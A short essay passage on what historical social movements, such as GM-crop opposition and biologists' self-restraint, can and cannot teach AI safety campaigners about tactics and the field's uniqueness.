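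An analogy can't establish a probability of success. To estimate one, researchers would need a representative set of similar movements, including the forgotten ones, and an agreed definition of success. An analogy also can't prove that a tactic will transfer. The planners in Bangladesh had good evidence that their project had worked in India, but they overlooked who controlled the food. Campaigners can reduce the risk of such mistakes by listing the conditions a tactic depended on, but they may miss one that nobody noticed in the original case because it was always there.

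Analogies also can't settle whether AI safety is unique, because people on either side can always find more similarities or differences between any two movements. The cases do show that other movements have achieved something despite facing several of the obstacles said to set AI safety apart. Opponents of GM crops won support over a harm that few people could see, and biologists restrained their own work. But none of these movements faced a shortage of time, an unseen harm, rival powers and critics who work for the industry all at once. Obstacles that campaigners have overcome separately may be much harder to overcome together, and we can't learn from the earlier cases how much harder.
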